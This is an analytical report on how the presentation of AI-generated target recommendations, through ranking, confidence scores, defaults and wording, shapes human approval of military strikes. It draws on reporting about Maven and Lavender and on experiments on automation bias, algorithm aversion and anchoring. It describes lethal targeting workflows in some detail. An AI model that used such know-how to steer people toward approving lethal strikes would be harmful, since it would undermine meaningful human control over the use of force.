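# How the ranking and framing of machine-generated target recommendations affect human choice

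## What does a commander see when software recommends targets?

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers information or recommendations to a person who makes the decision, as navigation software does when it proposes a route. Armed forces use such systems for supply, maintenance and planning, and now also for targeting, which means choosing the people or objects to attack and matching weapons to them. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2024, stresses that these systems do not make decisions, yet "directly and often significantly influence" the people who do. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) keeps the word "support" because the field uses it, but does not assume that the software always helps.

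What the software has found out about a target influences a commander's choice. The screen can also influence it through the order in which it lists targets, the number it shows beside each one, and what happens if the reviewer presses nothing. How much this presentation affects the choice is an open and practical question.

The United States used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) also cites reported use of AI-enabled decision support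 systems by Israel in Gaza and by belligerents in the Russia–Ukraine war.

### From raw data to an approved strike

Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into a cycle of four phases. Commanders set the goals; staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack; forces carry out the mission; staff then assess the effect. In practice the phases overlap and loop back. Software can help in any phase by flagging relevant information, forecasting what an enemy will do or recommending an action, but lists and priorities are mostly set in the second.

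The software first merges data from many sources into one picture, a step called data fusion. CSIS reports that the US command for the Middle East fed 179 data sources into Maven in 2024, whereas analysts had once carried printouts between terminals. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video for objects that look like targets. Each detection appears on an analyst's screen inside a yellow box with a label, which the analyst is supposed to check.

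A detection becomes a nomination when someone puts it forward as a candidate target for human approval, which can take only a few clicks. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes a demonstration in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer moved a detection into the targeting workflow with "left click, right click, left click". The software then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out the strike. The user compares them on time, distance and fuel, and can order the attack from the same interface.

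Nominations wait for review in an ordered list called a target queue, whose design varies by vendor. The software company Systematic describes a board that shows each target as a card, sorted by whether it is initiated, pending approval, accepted or completed, and colour-coded by the state of the engagement. Staff can read the colours without opening the individual records, which saves time but also means that somebody can manage a target through the board without having looked at its file.

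Several people review different things along the way. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out the American sequence:

1. A commander requests options for a given scenario.
2. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools.
3. A specialist known as a weaponeer matches targets with munitions.
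4. A lawyer informs the commander of the consequences of various strikes.
5. The plans directorate turns the database into a war plan.
6. The operations staff issues tasking orders to the units.

US policy still requires humans to select every target. Under British doctrine, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, a legal adviser at the review stage considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should.

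A commander therefore rarely starts from the raw detections. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an illustrative case in which analysts receive a ranked target list from the software, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. A targeting analyst picks the priority target and asks for strike options. The commander and the military lawyer become involved later, when the target is about to move and the only munition available has a larger blast radius. If real headquarters work like this, the ranking affects an analyst first, and an experiment that tested only commanders would miss the person most exposed to it.

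Holland Michel's report for the ICRC describes systems that merge several analytical steps, each of which once involved a person, into a single output that the user can only approve or reject. Rozouvan writes in *Special Report*, after conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026, that the company's platform can automate some workflows to the point where an operator approves a target and the system connects everything else from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave approval over a phone or tablet link.

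Public evidence on what these queues look like is uneven. CSIS, working from official demonstrations and Palantir's own documentation, describes Maven ranking the assets for a strike. NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*, a news article, reports that Maven also assigns confidence scores to potential targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Israel's Lavender system as ranking people by a risk score, with the highest-scored entries flagged for possible lethal action. It notes that this account comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Ranked target lists are therefore well reported, but outsiders cannot inspect one in operation. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that, across the field, it is hard to establish without privileged access what part the software played in any particular strike.

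### Six invented nominations

The queue below is invented. It describes no real system, place or operation, and it serves as a running example.

| Nomination | Confidence score | Label | Estimated civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | Rocket launcher | 6 |
| B | 0.88 | Command post | 3 |
| C | 0.81 | Ammunition store | 8 |
| D | 0.79 | Air-defence radar | 0 |
| E | 0.74 | Supply vehicle | 1 |
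| F | 0.66 | Drone workshop | 2 |

The confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely its classification is to be correct. The last column gives the number of civilians planners expect a strike to kill or injure.

Suppose the scores are well calibrated, so that out of every hundred nominations with a score of 0.92, ninety-two are what the label claims. The six scores add up to 4.80, so on average 4.8 of the six labels are right and 1.2 are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six labels are right is the product of the scores, about 25 per cent. A reviewer who looks at the rows one by one and sees a fairly high score on each may not notice that the list as a whole probably contains a mistake.

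A's score of 0.92 concerns only whether the object is a rocket launcher, not whether the launcher matters to the campaign or whether six civilian casualties would be excessive. The ICRC, in its observations on Holland Michel's report, holds that technical indicators can never replace the judgment of whether an attack is lawful, which the law assigns to humans. A score also carries over any error in the records it is based on, and those records can be years out of date. In February 2026, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. A fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change.

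Seven features of the queue can vary while the evidence in the system stays the same:

| Feature | Possible variations |
|---|---|
| Order | Highest score first puts A on top; lowest civilian harm first puts D on top |
| Score | D appears with "0.79", with a coloured bar, or with no score |
| Label | D appears as "air-defence radar" or as "high-threat emitter" |
| Wording | F is "66% likely to be a drone workshop" or "34% likely to be something else" |
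| Default action | A strike on A waits for approval, or goes ahead unless someone stops it |
| Number of items | The screen holds all six nominations, or only the first three |
| Options shown | The reviewer can strike or reject; or can also keep watching and request more intelligence |

Behavioural economists call this arrangement choice architecture, meaning the way a designer orders and presents options, including their defaults and wording. Every queue has a choice architecture, because the nominations have to appear in some order and something has to happen when the time for review runs out.

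Small design decisions can create distinctions that the evidence hardly supports. If the designer colours every score above 0.80 green, C turns green and D does not, although their scores differ by only 0.02, while A and C look alike despite a gap of 0.11. A larger change is to move from describing an object to recommending a response. In an ICRC example, one system classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. Another predicts with 85 per cent confidence that it is an enemy tank and a threat, and names long-range artillery as the best response.

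Wood and colleagues argue that people may accept a machine's assessment too readily because of how recommendations are presented and because of framing effects, which are changes in choice caused by describing the same facts differently. This is plausible, but the framing research they cite comes from general psychology and the study of public opinion, so it suggests a hypothesis about targeting without measuring the effect there.

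### Information, attention and inaction

A display can affect a choice by giving information, by directing attention, or by setting what happens if nobody acts.

A reviewer who prefers A to F because of their scores has learned something about the two targets. If the scores are accurate, changing the reviewer's mind in this way is the reason for having the software. Sorting the list by score adds no new information when the scores are visible. If they are hidden, the reviewer can see from the order that A scored higher than B, but not whether the gap is 0.04 or 0.40.

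The order of a target list can change which facts a reviewer uses, even when the facts themselves stay the same. Blanchard and Bruun observe that software that prioritises targets influences which ones a user sees and focuses on. Suppose a reviewer has time to open only two records. If the queue is sorted by score, she opens A and B, and never compares them with nomination D, which is fourth in the queue and has no expected civilian harm. She would open D and E if the same queue were sorted by expected civilian harm, lowest first. War on the Rocks uses the phrase "triage trap" for the more severe case, in which the workflow determines which options a commander ever sees.

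The last route, the default when nobody responds, affects the outcome even if the reviewer reads nothing. In consent mode, nothing proceeds until a person approves it. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, requires human approval before any recommendation that could affect weapons takes effect. In veto mode, a proposal proceeds unless a person stops it in time. If a radio call distracts the reviewer from target A until the time for a veto has passed, A is attacked in veto mode but not in consent mode, although she has formed no opinion of A in either case. The mode can be a configuration setting. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot missile system, which leaves the engagement to the operator in manual mode and engages the selected target independently in "auto-fire" mode.

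A single feature can affect a reviewer's choice in more than one of these ways. She may open A first because it is at the top, or she may take the top position as a sign that A is important. An observer sees only that she picks A, so distinguishing the two explanations requires an experiment that changes the order while holding the scores and records constant.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is relying on it less than its accuracy warrants. Blanchard and Bruun quote a common alternative definition of automation bias as trusting automated outputs above one's own critical deliberation. That definition leaves out accuracy, so it would include a reviewer who defers to a system that is right more often than she is, even though she may be acting sensibly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the US Military Academy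 with the general public on both errors. A display can also affect choices in ways that neither error covers. For example, a reviewer may distrust every score in the queue and still choose from its first two rows.

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must actually decide on the use of force, not just formally approve it. The ICRC considers it essential and asks for systems whose users can understand and challenge the output and have enough time to deliberate. Whether clicking to approve a target meets the standard is now politically disputed. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

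War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by a thousand strikes to get 86 seconds, a figure often cited in this dispute, and presents it as the time available for each targeting decision. This assumes that the decisions were made one after another, all within that day. But large staffs work in parallel, and Defense One describes a process in which Maven helps fill a database of possible targets before a conflict as well as during it. Some nominations may have had weeks of scrutiny and others a few seconds, and we can't tell which from the number of strikes.

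## Do soldiers follow machine recommendations?

When software proposes a target, a reviewer can wrongly accept the recommendation or wrongly reject it. Both errors have killed people in air defence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths, in an organisation that habitually favoured the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* recounts the opposite error, in which the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

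Legal and ethical scholars who write about military software worry mostly that people will accept too many of its recommendations. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that scholars often assume automation bias without evidence and overlook research in which people hesitate to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion both depend on how accurate the machine is, so an experiment on either has to establish that accuracy and how well people do without the machine's advice. Targeting experiments handle both very differently, which explains much of why their results differ.

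### Changing an answer after advice

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022, before chatbots were in everyday use. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden.

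In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the survey described either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still undergoing testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right or wrong, regardless of how the adviser was described.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. They argue that beginners distrust AI, people with some exposure trust it too readily, and the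 well informed come closest to the right level of trust.

The curve shows how much the advice influenced participants' answers, but it doesn't distinguish right advice from wrong. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53 per cent, when guessing would give 50 per cent. It is reasonable for someone who is close to guessing to change their answer when a well-tested algorithm disagrees. Skill mattered somewhat. After AI advice, people who had failed every practice round changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

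Kahn and Horowitz then worked with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point to give the same task to cadets in May 2025. They contacted 529 cadets, and 236 took part for a small amount of course credit. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians.

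They also changed their answers about half as often, in 6.5 per cent of cases compared with 11.6 per cent. The article's summary table gives higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, so the ratio between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.

The cadets changed their answers almost as often when the advice came from a human (6.1 per cent of the time) as when it came from an algorithm (6.5 per cent). The description of the adviser mattered more. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told that the source was well tested, and 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. The description made little difference to the civilians, who changed their answers 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of the time, respectively.

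The article treats the cadets' reaction as a sign of good calibration, since testing is normally a good reason to trust a system. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice, yet this one sentence on the screen nearly doubled the advice's influence. A "validated" badge beside nomination A in the invented queue might affect trained officers in the same way, even if the validation had covered other terrain or other kinds of target.

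### What the error rates count

Kahn and her co-authors measured automation bias directly by looking only at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent) for civilians.

The article's regression puts the same error at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The figures are higher because the regression counts only trials with wrong advice, whereas the simple percentages also include trials with right advice, in which nobody could make this error. Wrong advice came up about half the time, so removing the other trials roughly halves the denominator:

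| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice, assuming half were wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Regression estimate, with 95% confidence interval | 8.3% (4.4–12.1) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3) |

The small remaining differences come from the regression's adjustments for factors such as age, sex and practice scores, and from the smaller set of trials it uses. For estimating how often an officer will go along with a bad nomination, 8.3 per cent is a better starting point than 3.9 per cent.

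The 8.3 per cent figure probably understates the influence of bad advice. In some of the trials, the participant's first answer was already wrong and the advice confirmed it, which the study did not count as following. The chance that wrong advice overturns a right answer must therefore be higher. The adjustment would be larger for civilians, who gave fewer right first answers.

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. The article reports that cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. These percentages use the same denominators, 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for civilians. If only about half of those trials contained correct advice, the highest possible rate was about 50 per cent, and the cadets would have failed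 to follow correct advice in 229 of the roughly 258 trials that contained it.

Since the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice, many of those 229 answers were probably correct to begin with. The study counted cadets as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, so it appears to have classed those who already agreed with the algorithm as averse to it. Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. Prior agreement is a more basic problem, and because of it the study provides little evidence about algorithm aversion in either group.

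The evidence for a gap in automation bias is stronger. With the other variables held constant, the odds that a cadet followed wrong advice were about 0.39 times those of a civilian. Military education and exposure to AI may explain this, according to the article, but in its regression AI background did not predict whether people followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Of the cadets, 72 per cent were male, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians, and the cadets took the survey three years later.

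The cadets were also more sceptical of AI than the civilians. Among civilians, those who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points. Some combination of skill, scepticism and training may explain the cadets' behaviour, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes, or whether a major with fifteen years of service would behave like a cadet.

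### Approving a strike

Identifying an aircraft is only part of a targeting decision. In *Black Box Warfare*, published online by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested something closer to approving a strike. They built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the comparison as one between target intelligence from AI and from human analysts.

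According to Shereshevsky's summary, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a machine, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information eliminated the gap. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls this "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" but does not give the size of the effect. A commenter on Schneier's post who discusses the paper's tables reports that the second experiment supplied three points of source data with each scenario, and that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

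This is the most relevant sample so far, and the result counts against the prediction that soldiers will defer to a machine simply because it is a machine. Shereshevsky stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations.

The comparison also does not show whether participants deferred too much to both sources and so approved too many strikes overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence justified half of the strikes proposed by each source, and that participants approved 80 per cent when a human officer supplied the intelligence and 70 per cent when the software did. The experiment would show a ten-point aversion to the algorithm, even though the approval rate would be 20 points too high for the software's proposals and 30 points too high for the officer's.

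Lower approval need not be an error either. An officer who has reason to believe that an unexplained output is less reliable than a colleague's report should ask for more information before approving a strike that may kill civilians. The gap closed when participants saw more detail, which fits this reading. Perhaps they had lacked information and, once they had it, no longer cared who supplied it.

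It is unclear whether the extra detail improved the officers' decisions. The abstract reports "more thoughtful evaluations", which is encouraging, but an explanation can also raise approval of good and bad nominations alike without helping officers tell them apart. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI. A designer could test the effect by planting errors in some nominations and checking whether the added detail helped officers reject them.

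The Israeli result seems to conflict with press reports about Gaza. One of Schneier's readers quotes the paper's mention of reports that operators approved suggestions from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds, and wonders whether participants acted differently because researchers were watching. Kahn and her co-authors, in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably incorrect. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that human commanders accepted.

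Both accounts are also consistent with an explanation that has little to do with individual trust. If a headquarters orders its staff to approve every nomination scoring above 0.80, a reviewer who passes A, B and C in a few seconds each may be obeying the order, even if she privately distrusts the software. An experiment that asks individuals for their own decision would not measure the effect of such an order.

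### Following random advice

The strongest evidence of deference comes from civilians. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, presented their task as a simulated drone mission and reminded participants that errors could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall, with no time limit, which symbol it had carried.

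After participants made an initial identification, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then revise their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile or withdraw. In the first experiment, with 135 people from a university sample, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed, and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, the figures were 67.3 and 66.7 per cent.

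Reversing their answers made participants less accurate. In the first experiment, 72.1 per cent of first answers were right, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

The robot's human appearance had little effect on how often participants deferred to it. In the second experiment, they deferred in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with the expressive humanoid and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a version that only displayed its classification in a text box during the task. This is relevant to targeting software, which usually has no face or voice.

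Holbrook and colleagues call the behaviour overtrust, and measured against the robot's actual accuracy it was. They add that people might have inferred that something was wrong with an agent that disagreed half the time. That inference would have been very difficult. If a participant is right 72 per cent of the time and has an independent partner who is just as good, the two will disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

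0.72 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.72 ≈ 0.40

Over 12 trials, the robot would disagree with a participant about five times, compared with six for a robot answering at random. That difference is too small for anyone to tell a competent robot from one answering at random, and the participants received no feedback on who had been right. They had rated the robot as more capable than themselves, at 3.78 against 2.85 on a five-point scale in the second experiment. Given that belief, it made sense to change an answer they were unsure of. Their mistake was forming the belief on so little evidence, after the robot had told them it was fallible.

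### Why the results differ

The headline numbers differ more than the behaviour does because the studies use different denominators. Holbrook and colleagues report how often people changed an answer when the advice contradicted it, while Horowitz and Kahn report how often they did so after any advice, including advice that agreed with them.

The two rates can be made more comparable by estimating how often people switched when the advice contradicted them. If *p* is the chance that a first answer is right, and the advice is right half the time whatever that answer is, the chance that the advice contradicts it is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is ½ for any level of skill. People rarely abandon an answer that the adviser supports; in Holbrook's experiments they did so in 1.2 and 2.2 per cent of cases. Doubling the overall switching rate therefore approximates the rate among disagreements. For Horowitz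 and Kahn's 9,000 adults, 23 per cent becomes about 46 per cent, not so far below Holbrook's 58.3. For the cadets, the same conversion gives between 13 and 28 per cent, depending on which of the article's two overall rates is used.

A real difference remains after this correction, and the designs suggest where it comes from.

| Study | Participants | What they could check | Source of advice | Main result |
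|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | A partly hidden aircraft, in 7 or 10 seconds | AI or human, right half the time | 23% of answers changed after advice |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | 236 cadets, 702 young civilians | The same | The same | Wrong AI advice followed in 8.3% and 18.2% of trials that contained it |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | A strike scenario with less or more detail | AI or human | Lower approval for AI, with no gap once detail was added |
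| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 and 423 civilians | Their memory of a briefly shown symbol | Robot only, at random | 58.3% and 67.3% of answers reversed on disagreement |

The opportunity to check the advice probably matters most. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants who doubted the algorithm could compare the wing with the guide. In the drone task, they had unlimited time to think, but the evidence was no longer visible. Confidence followed the same pattern in the first experiment, where participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed it. Difficulty had a smaller effect in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, where the harder rounds raised the rate of switching by three or four percentage points.

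Time pressure explains less than one might expect, since the study without a deadline had the highest rates of reversal. Giving a reviewer ten minutes instead of one may help little if the reviewer has no records to check and no one to call.

High stakes did not reliably make people sceptical of the machine. The Israeli participants became more reluctant to approve its strikes as the expected collateral damage rose, but Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot even after being reminded that children might die. They were still less willing to change an identification from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally, so they kept some caution about killing despite the robot's influence. In the Israeli study, both sources proposed strikes with the same potential for harm, so general caution can't explain the gap between them, and something about hearing the proposal from a machine added to the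 participants' hesitation.

Holbrook and colleagues also did not include a human adviser in their design, so people might have deferred just as often to a confident stranger. The two findings can both be true, because their study measured how much people defer to a machine, while the Israeli study compared deference to a machine with deference to a person.

The largest remaining unknown is how much the differences between the samples matter. Holbrook and colleagues did not require participants to have military experience, and they call for tests with soldiers and police. The cadets' low rate in the aircraft task suggests that soldiers might resist random advice better than students did. But the cadets were also good at the task and could see the evidence, so it would be unwise to rely on that inference.

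There is reason to expect soldiers to defer to machines more in the field than people did in any of these experiments. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Reviewers come to trust a targeting system that has been right for weeks, as they would not trust an adviser that is right half the time, and they stop looking for its rare errors.

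A reasonable working hypothesis is that reviewers resist bad recommendations when they know the task and can inspect the evidence, but accept them when they are unsure and can't inspect it. The same officer could do both in one shift, depending on whether each nomination comes with a readable file.

### What a change of source leaves unmeasured

The Israeli experiment and the two aircraft surveys change who gives the advice. This is a different manipulation from changing how a screen presents it. Suppose researchers show the six invented nominations to two groups of officers, sorted by confidence score in both cases, and tell one group that analysts compiled the list and the other that software did. Nomination A is at the top for everyone. Now suppose that the top position adds 15 percentage points to A's chance of selection:

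| Source named on the screen | A chosen without the effect of position | A chosen when it is first |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 50% | 65% |
| Software | 40% | 55% |

The researchers see only the right-hand column, and they correctly report a ten-point aversion to the software. The order of the list adds 15 points in both groups, so its effect cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's result from the other's. The ten points therefore don't prove that officers resist the machine, because the order of the list has a larger influence in the opposite direction.

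Comparing sources can miss the effect of a default action in the same way. In veto mode, distracted operators may let the strike on A through equally often whether the screen credits an analyst or an algorithm. The comparison could then show no difference between sources even if the default decided a large share of the outcomes. To measure the effect of the order or the default, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the source the same.

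The aircraft and drone tasks are also limited because they present one object and ask for one of two answers, whereas someone working through a target queue also decides which nominations to open. Participants in those tasks commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which may itself protect their judgment, but in a queue of ready-made nominations the advice comes first. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues imagine a camera feed that points out weapons and vehicles to a soldier, but participants in the aircraft and drone tasks don't choose among labelled detections of that kind.

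Studies of trust are even less direct evidence of how soldiers choose targets. In *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025), Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment with US military officers, varying several features of a hypothetical system at once to find out which ones affected their judgments. The officers' trust in AI for strategic deliberation depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. This helps explain which systems officers would welcome, but an officer who says she distrusts a system may still strike the first target it lists.

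The number of targets a machine recommends can outweigh soldiers' aversion to following its recommendations. Shereshevsky considers this the more profound risk, though he notes that this argument is theoretical and does not rest on the experiment. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or process more targets. He contrasts a human-led process that identifies a hundred legitimate targets in a year with a system that generates fifty a day.

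The approval rates in this example are invented, but the nomination figures are his. Officers who approve 80 per cent of the 100 human-led nominations authorise 80 strikes a year. If they distrust the software so much that they approve only 40 per cent of its 18,250 nominations, they authorise 7,300. An experiment comparing approval rates by source would find a 40-point aversion to the algorithm, even though the number of approved strikes had risen about ninetyfold.

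## How far does a score or first suggestion pull judgment?

The number beside a nomination can influence even a reviewer who distrusts the software. Anchoring is the influence of an initial number or suggestion on a later judgment. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the best-known demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. They had people spin a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65, say whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65, although the number had nothing to do with the question.

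Unlike the wheel, a confidence score should contain information, so how far a reviewer moves towards it doesn't by itself show whether she has made a mistake.

### Measuring the pull

Weight of advice is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a reviewer studies the imagery for nomination B in the invented queue and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance it is a command post. She then sees the system's score of 0.88 and revises her estimate to 70 per cent. She has moved 30 of the 48 points between her first estimate and the score, so the weight of advice is 30/48, or 0.63. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the score and 1 if she had adopted it.

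Researchers usually collect these numbers as in the aircraft surveys, by having people answer, see advice and then give a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls this the judge-advisor system. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI assistance in pathology, reports a mean of 0.51 on a normalised version of the measure, so on average the experts moved about halfway from their first assessment to the AI's advice. They moved towards the advice whether doing so would improve or worsen that assessment.

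The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the reviewer had begun at 88 per cent, the advised figure, the formula would divide by zero. The pathology researchers excluded such cases. If she had begun at 86 and ended at 90, her weight of advice would be 2, although she had moved only four points.

A queue that displays its scores from the start leaves no first estimate to measure. The anchoring index solves this by comparing two groups who see the same evidence with different numbers:

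anchoring index = difference between the groups' mean judgments ÷ difference between the numbers shown

If one group sees a score of 0.60 and puts the probability that the target is genuine at 0.62 on average, while the other sees 0.90 and puts it at 0.74, the index is 0.12/0.30, or 0.40. Each increase of 0.10 in the displayed score raises the average judgment by 0.04. The same calculation for the wheel of fortune, using medians, gives 20/55, or 0.36.

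The index also isolates the score's effect better than the weight of advice does. A reviewer may revise her estimate because she has looked at the image twice, and the weight of advice would count that change as an effect of the score. Researchers can correct for this with a control group that takes a second look without seeing a score.

### Estate agents and judges

In 1987, Northcraft and Neale tested whether expertise protects people from anchoring. They had students and estate agents tour a house and appraise it, and both groups gave higher appraisals when the listing price was higher. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* later reported an anchoring index of 67 per cent for estate agents in another experiment. At that rate, raising the listing price by €10,000 would raise the average estimate by €6,700.

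Sellers know things about their houses and may set their prices accordingly, so these results don't prove that the agents made an error. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack avoided this problem by giving legal professionals numbers they knew were random.

In one of the experiments, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The instructions said the demand was a random number. Participants said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence as if they were the judge. Those who had seen nine months gave longer sentences.

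Some participants might not have believed the instructions, so in another experiment participants produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. According to Englich, these participants were junior lawyers with some courtroom experience. The group that threw nine gave longer sentences, although 79 per cent of the participants said afterwards that the dice were irrelevant to their decision. Popular accounts, including one on interest.co.nz, describe the participants as judges and put the average sentences at five months for those who threw three and eight months for those who threw nine.

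*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) calculates both effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. The effect was 0.71 for the random demand and 0.80 for the dice. If answers follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.80 means that about 79 per cent of the high group's answers are above the low group's average. Both experiments were small, with 39 and 52 participants.

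*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who heard him demand 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who heard him demand 12. The anchoring index, which is the difference in sentences divided by the 22-month difference in demands, was about 0.36.

In the studies that Englich reviews, experts in criminal law were more certain of their sentences than inexperienced colleagues were, but no less influenced by the anchor. Their certainty did not correlate with how much the anchor moved them. Asking officers whether a score affected their judgment would therefore be a poor way to find out.

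A second reviewer may not help either. Englich and her colleagues gave defence lawyers a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 12 or 34 months. The lawyers recommended longer sentences after the higher demand, and none of them reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor. The researchers then gave both the demand and the lawyers' recommendations to a new group of judges and prosecutors. The demand affected the sentences this group chose mainly through the defence lawyers' recommendations. A military lawyer who sees the same 0.88 score as the analyst could similarly pass on its influence while appearing to provide an independent check.

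### What later research has found

Larger reviews confirm the effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average at 0.825 standard deviations, and the effect remains large after a correction for publication bias. In law, Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The effect was 0.91 for high versus low anchors and 0.58 for an anchor versus none, though they warn of possible publication bias.

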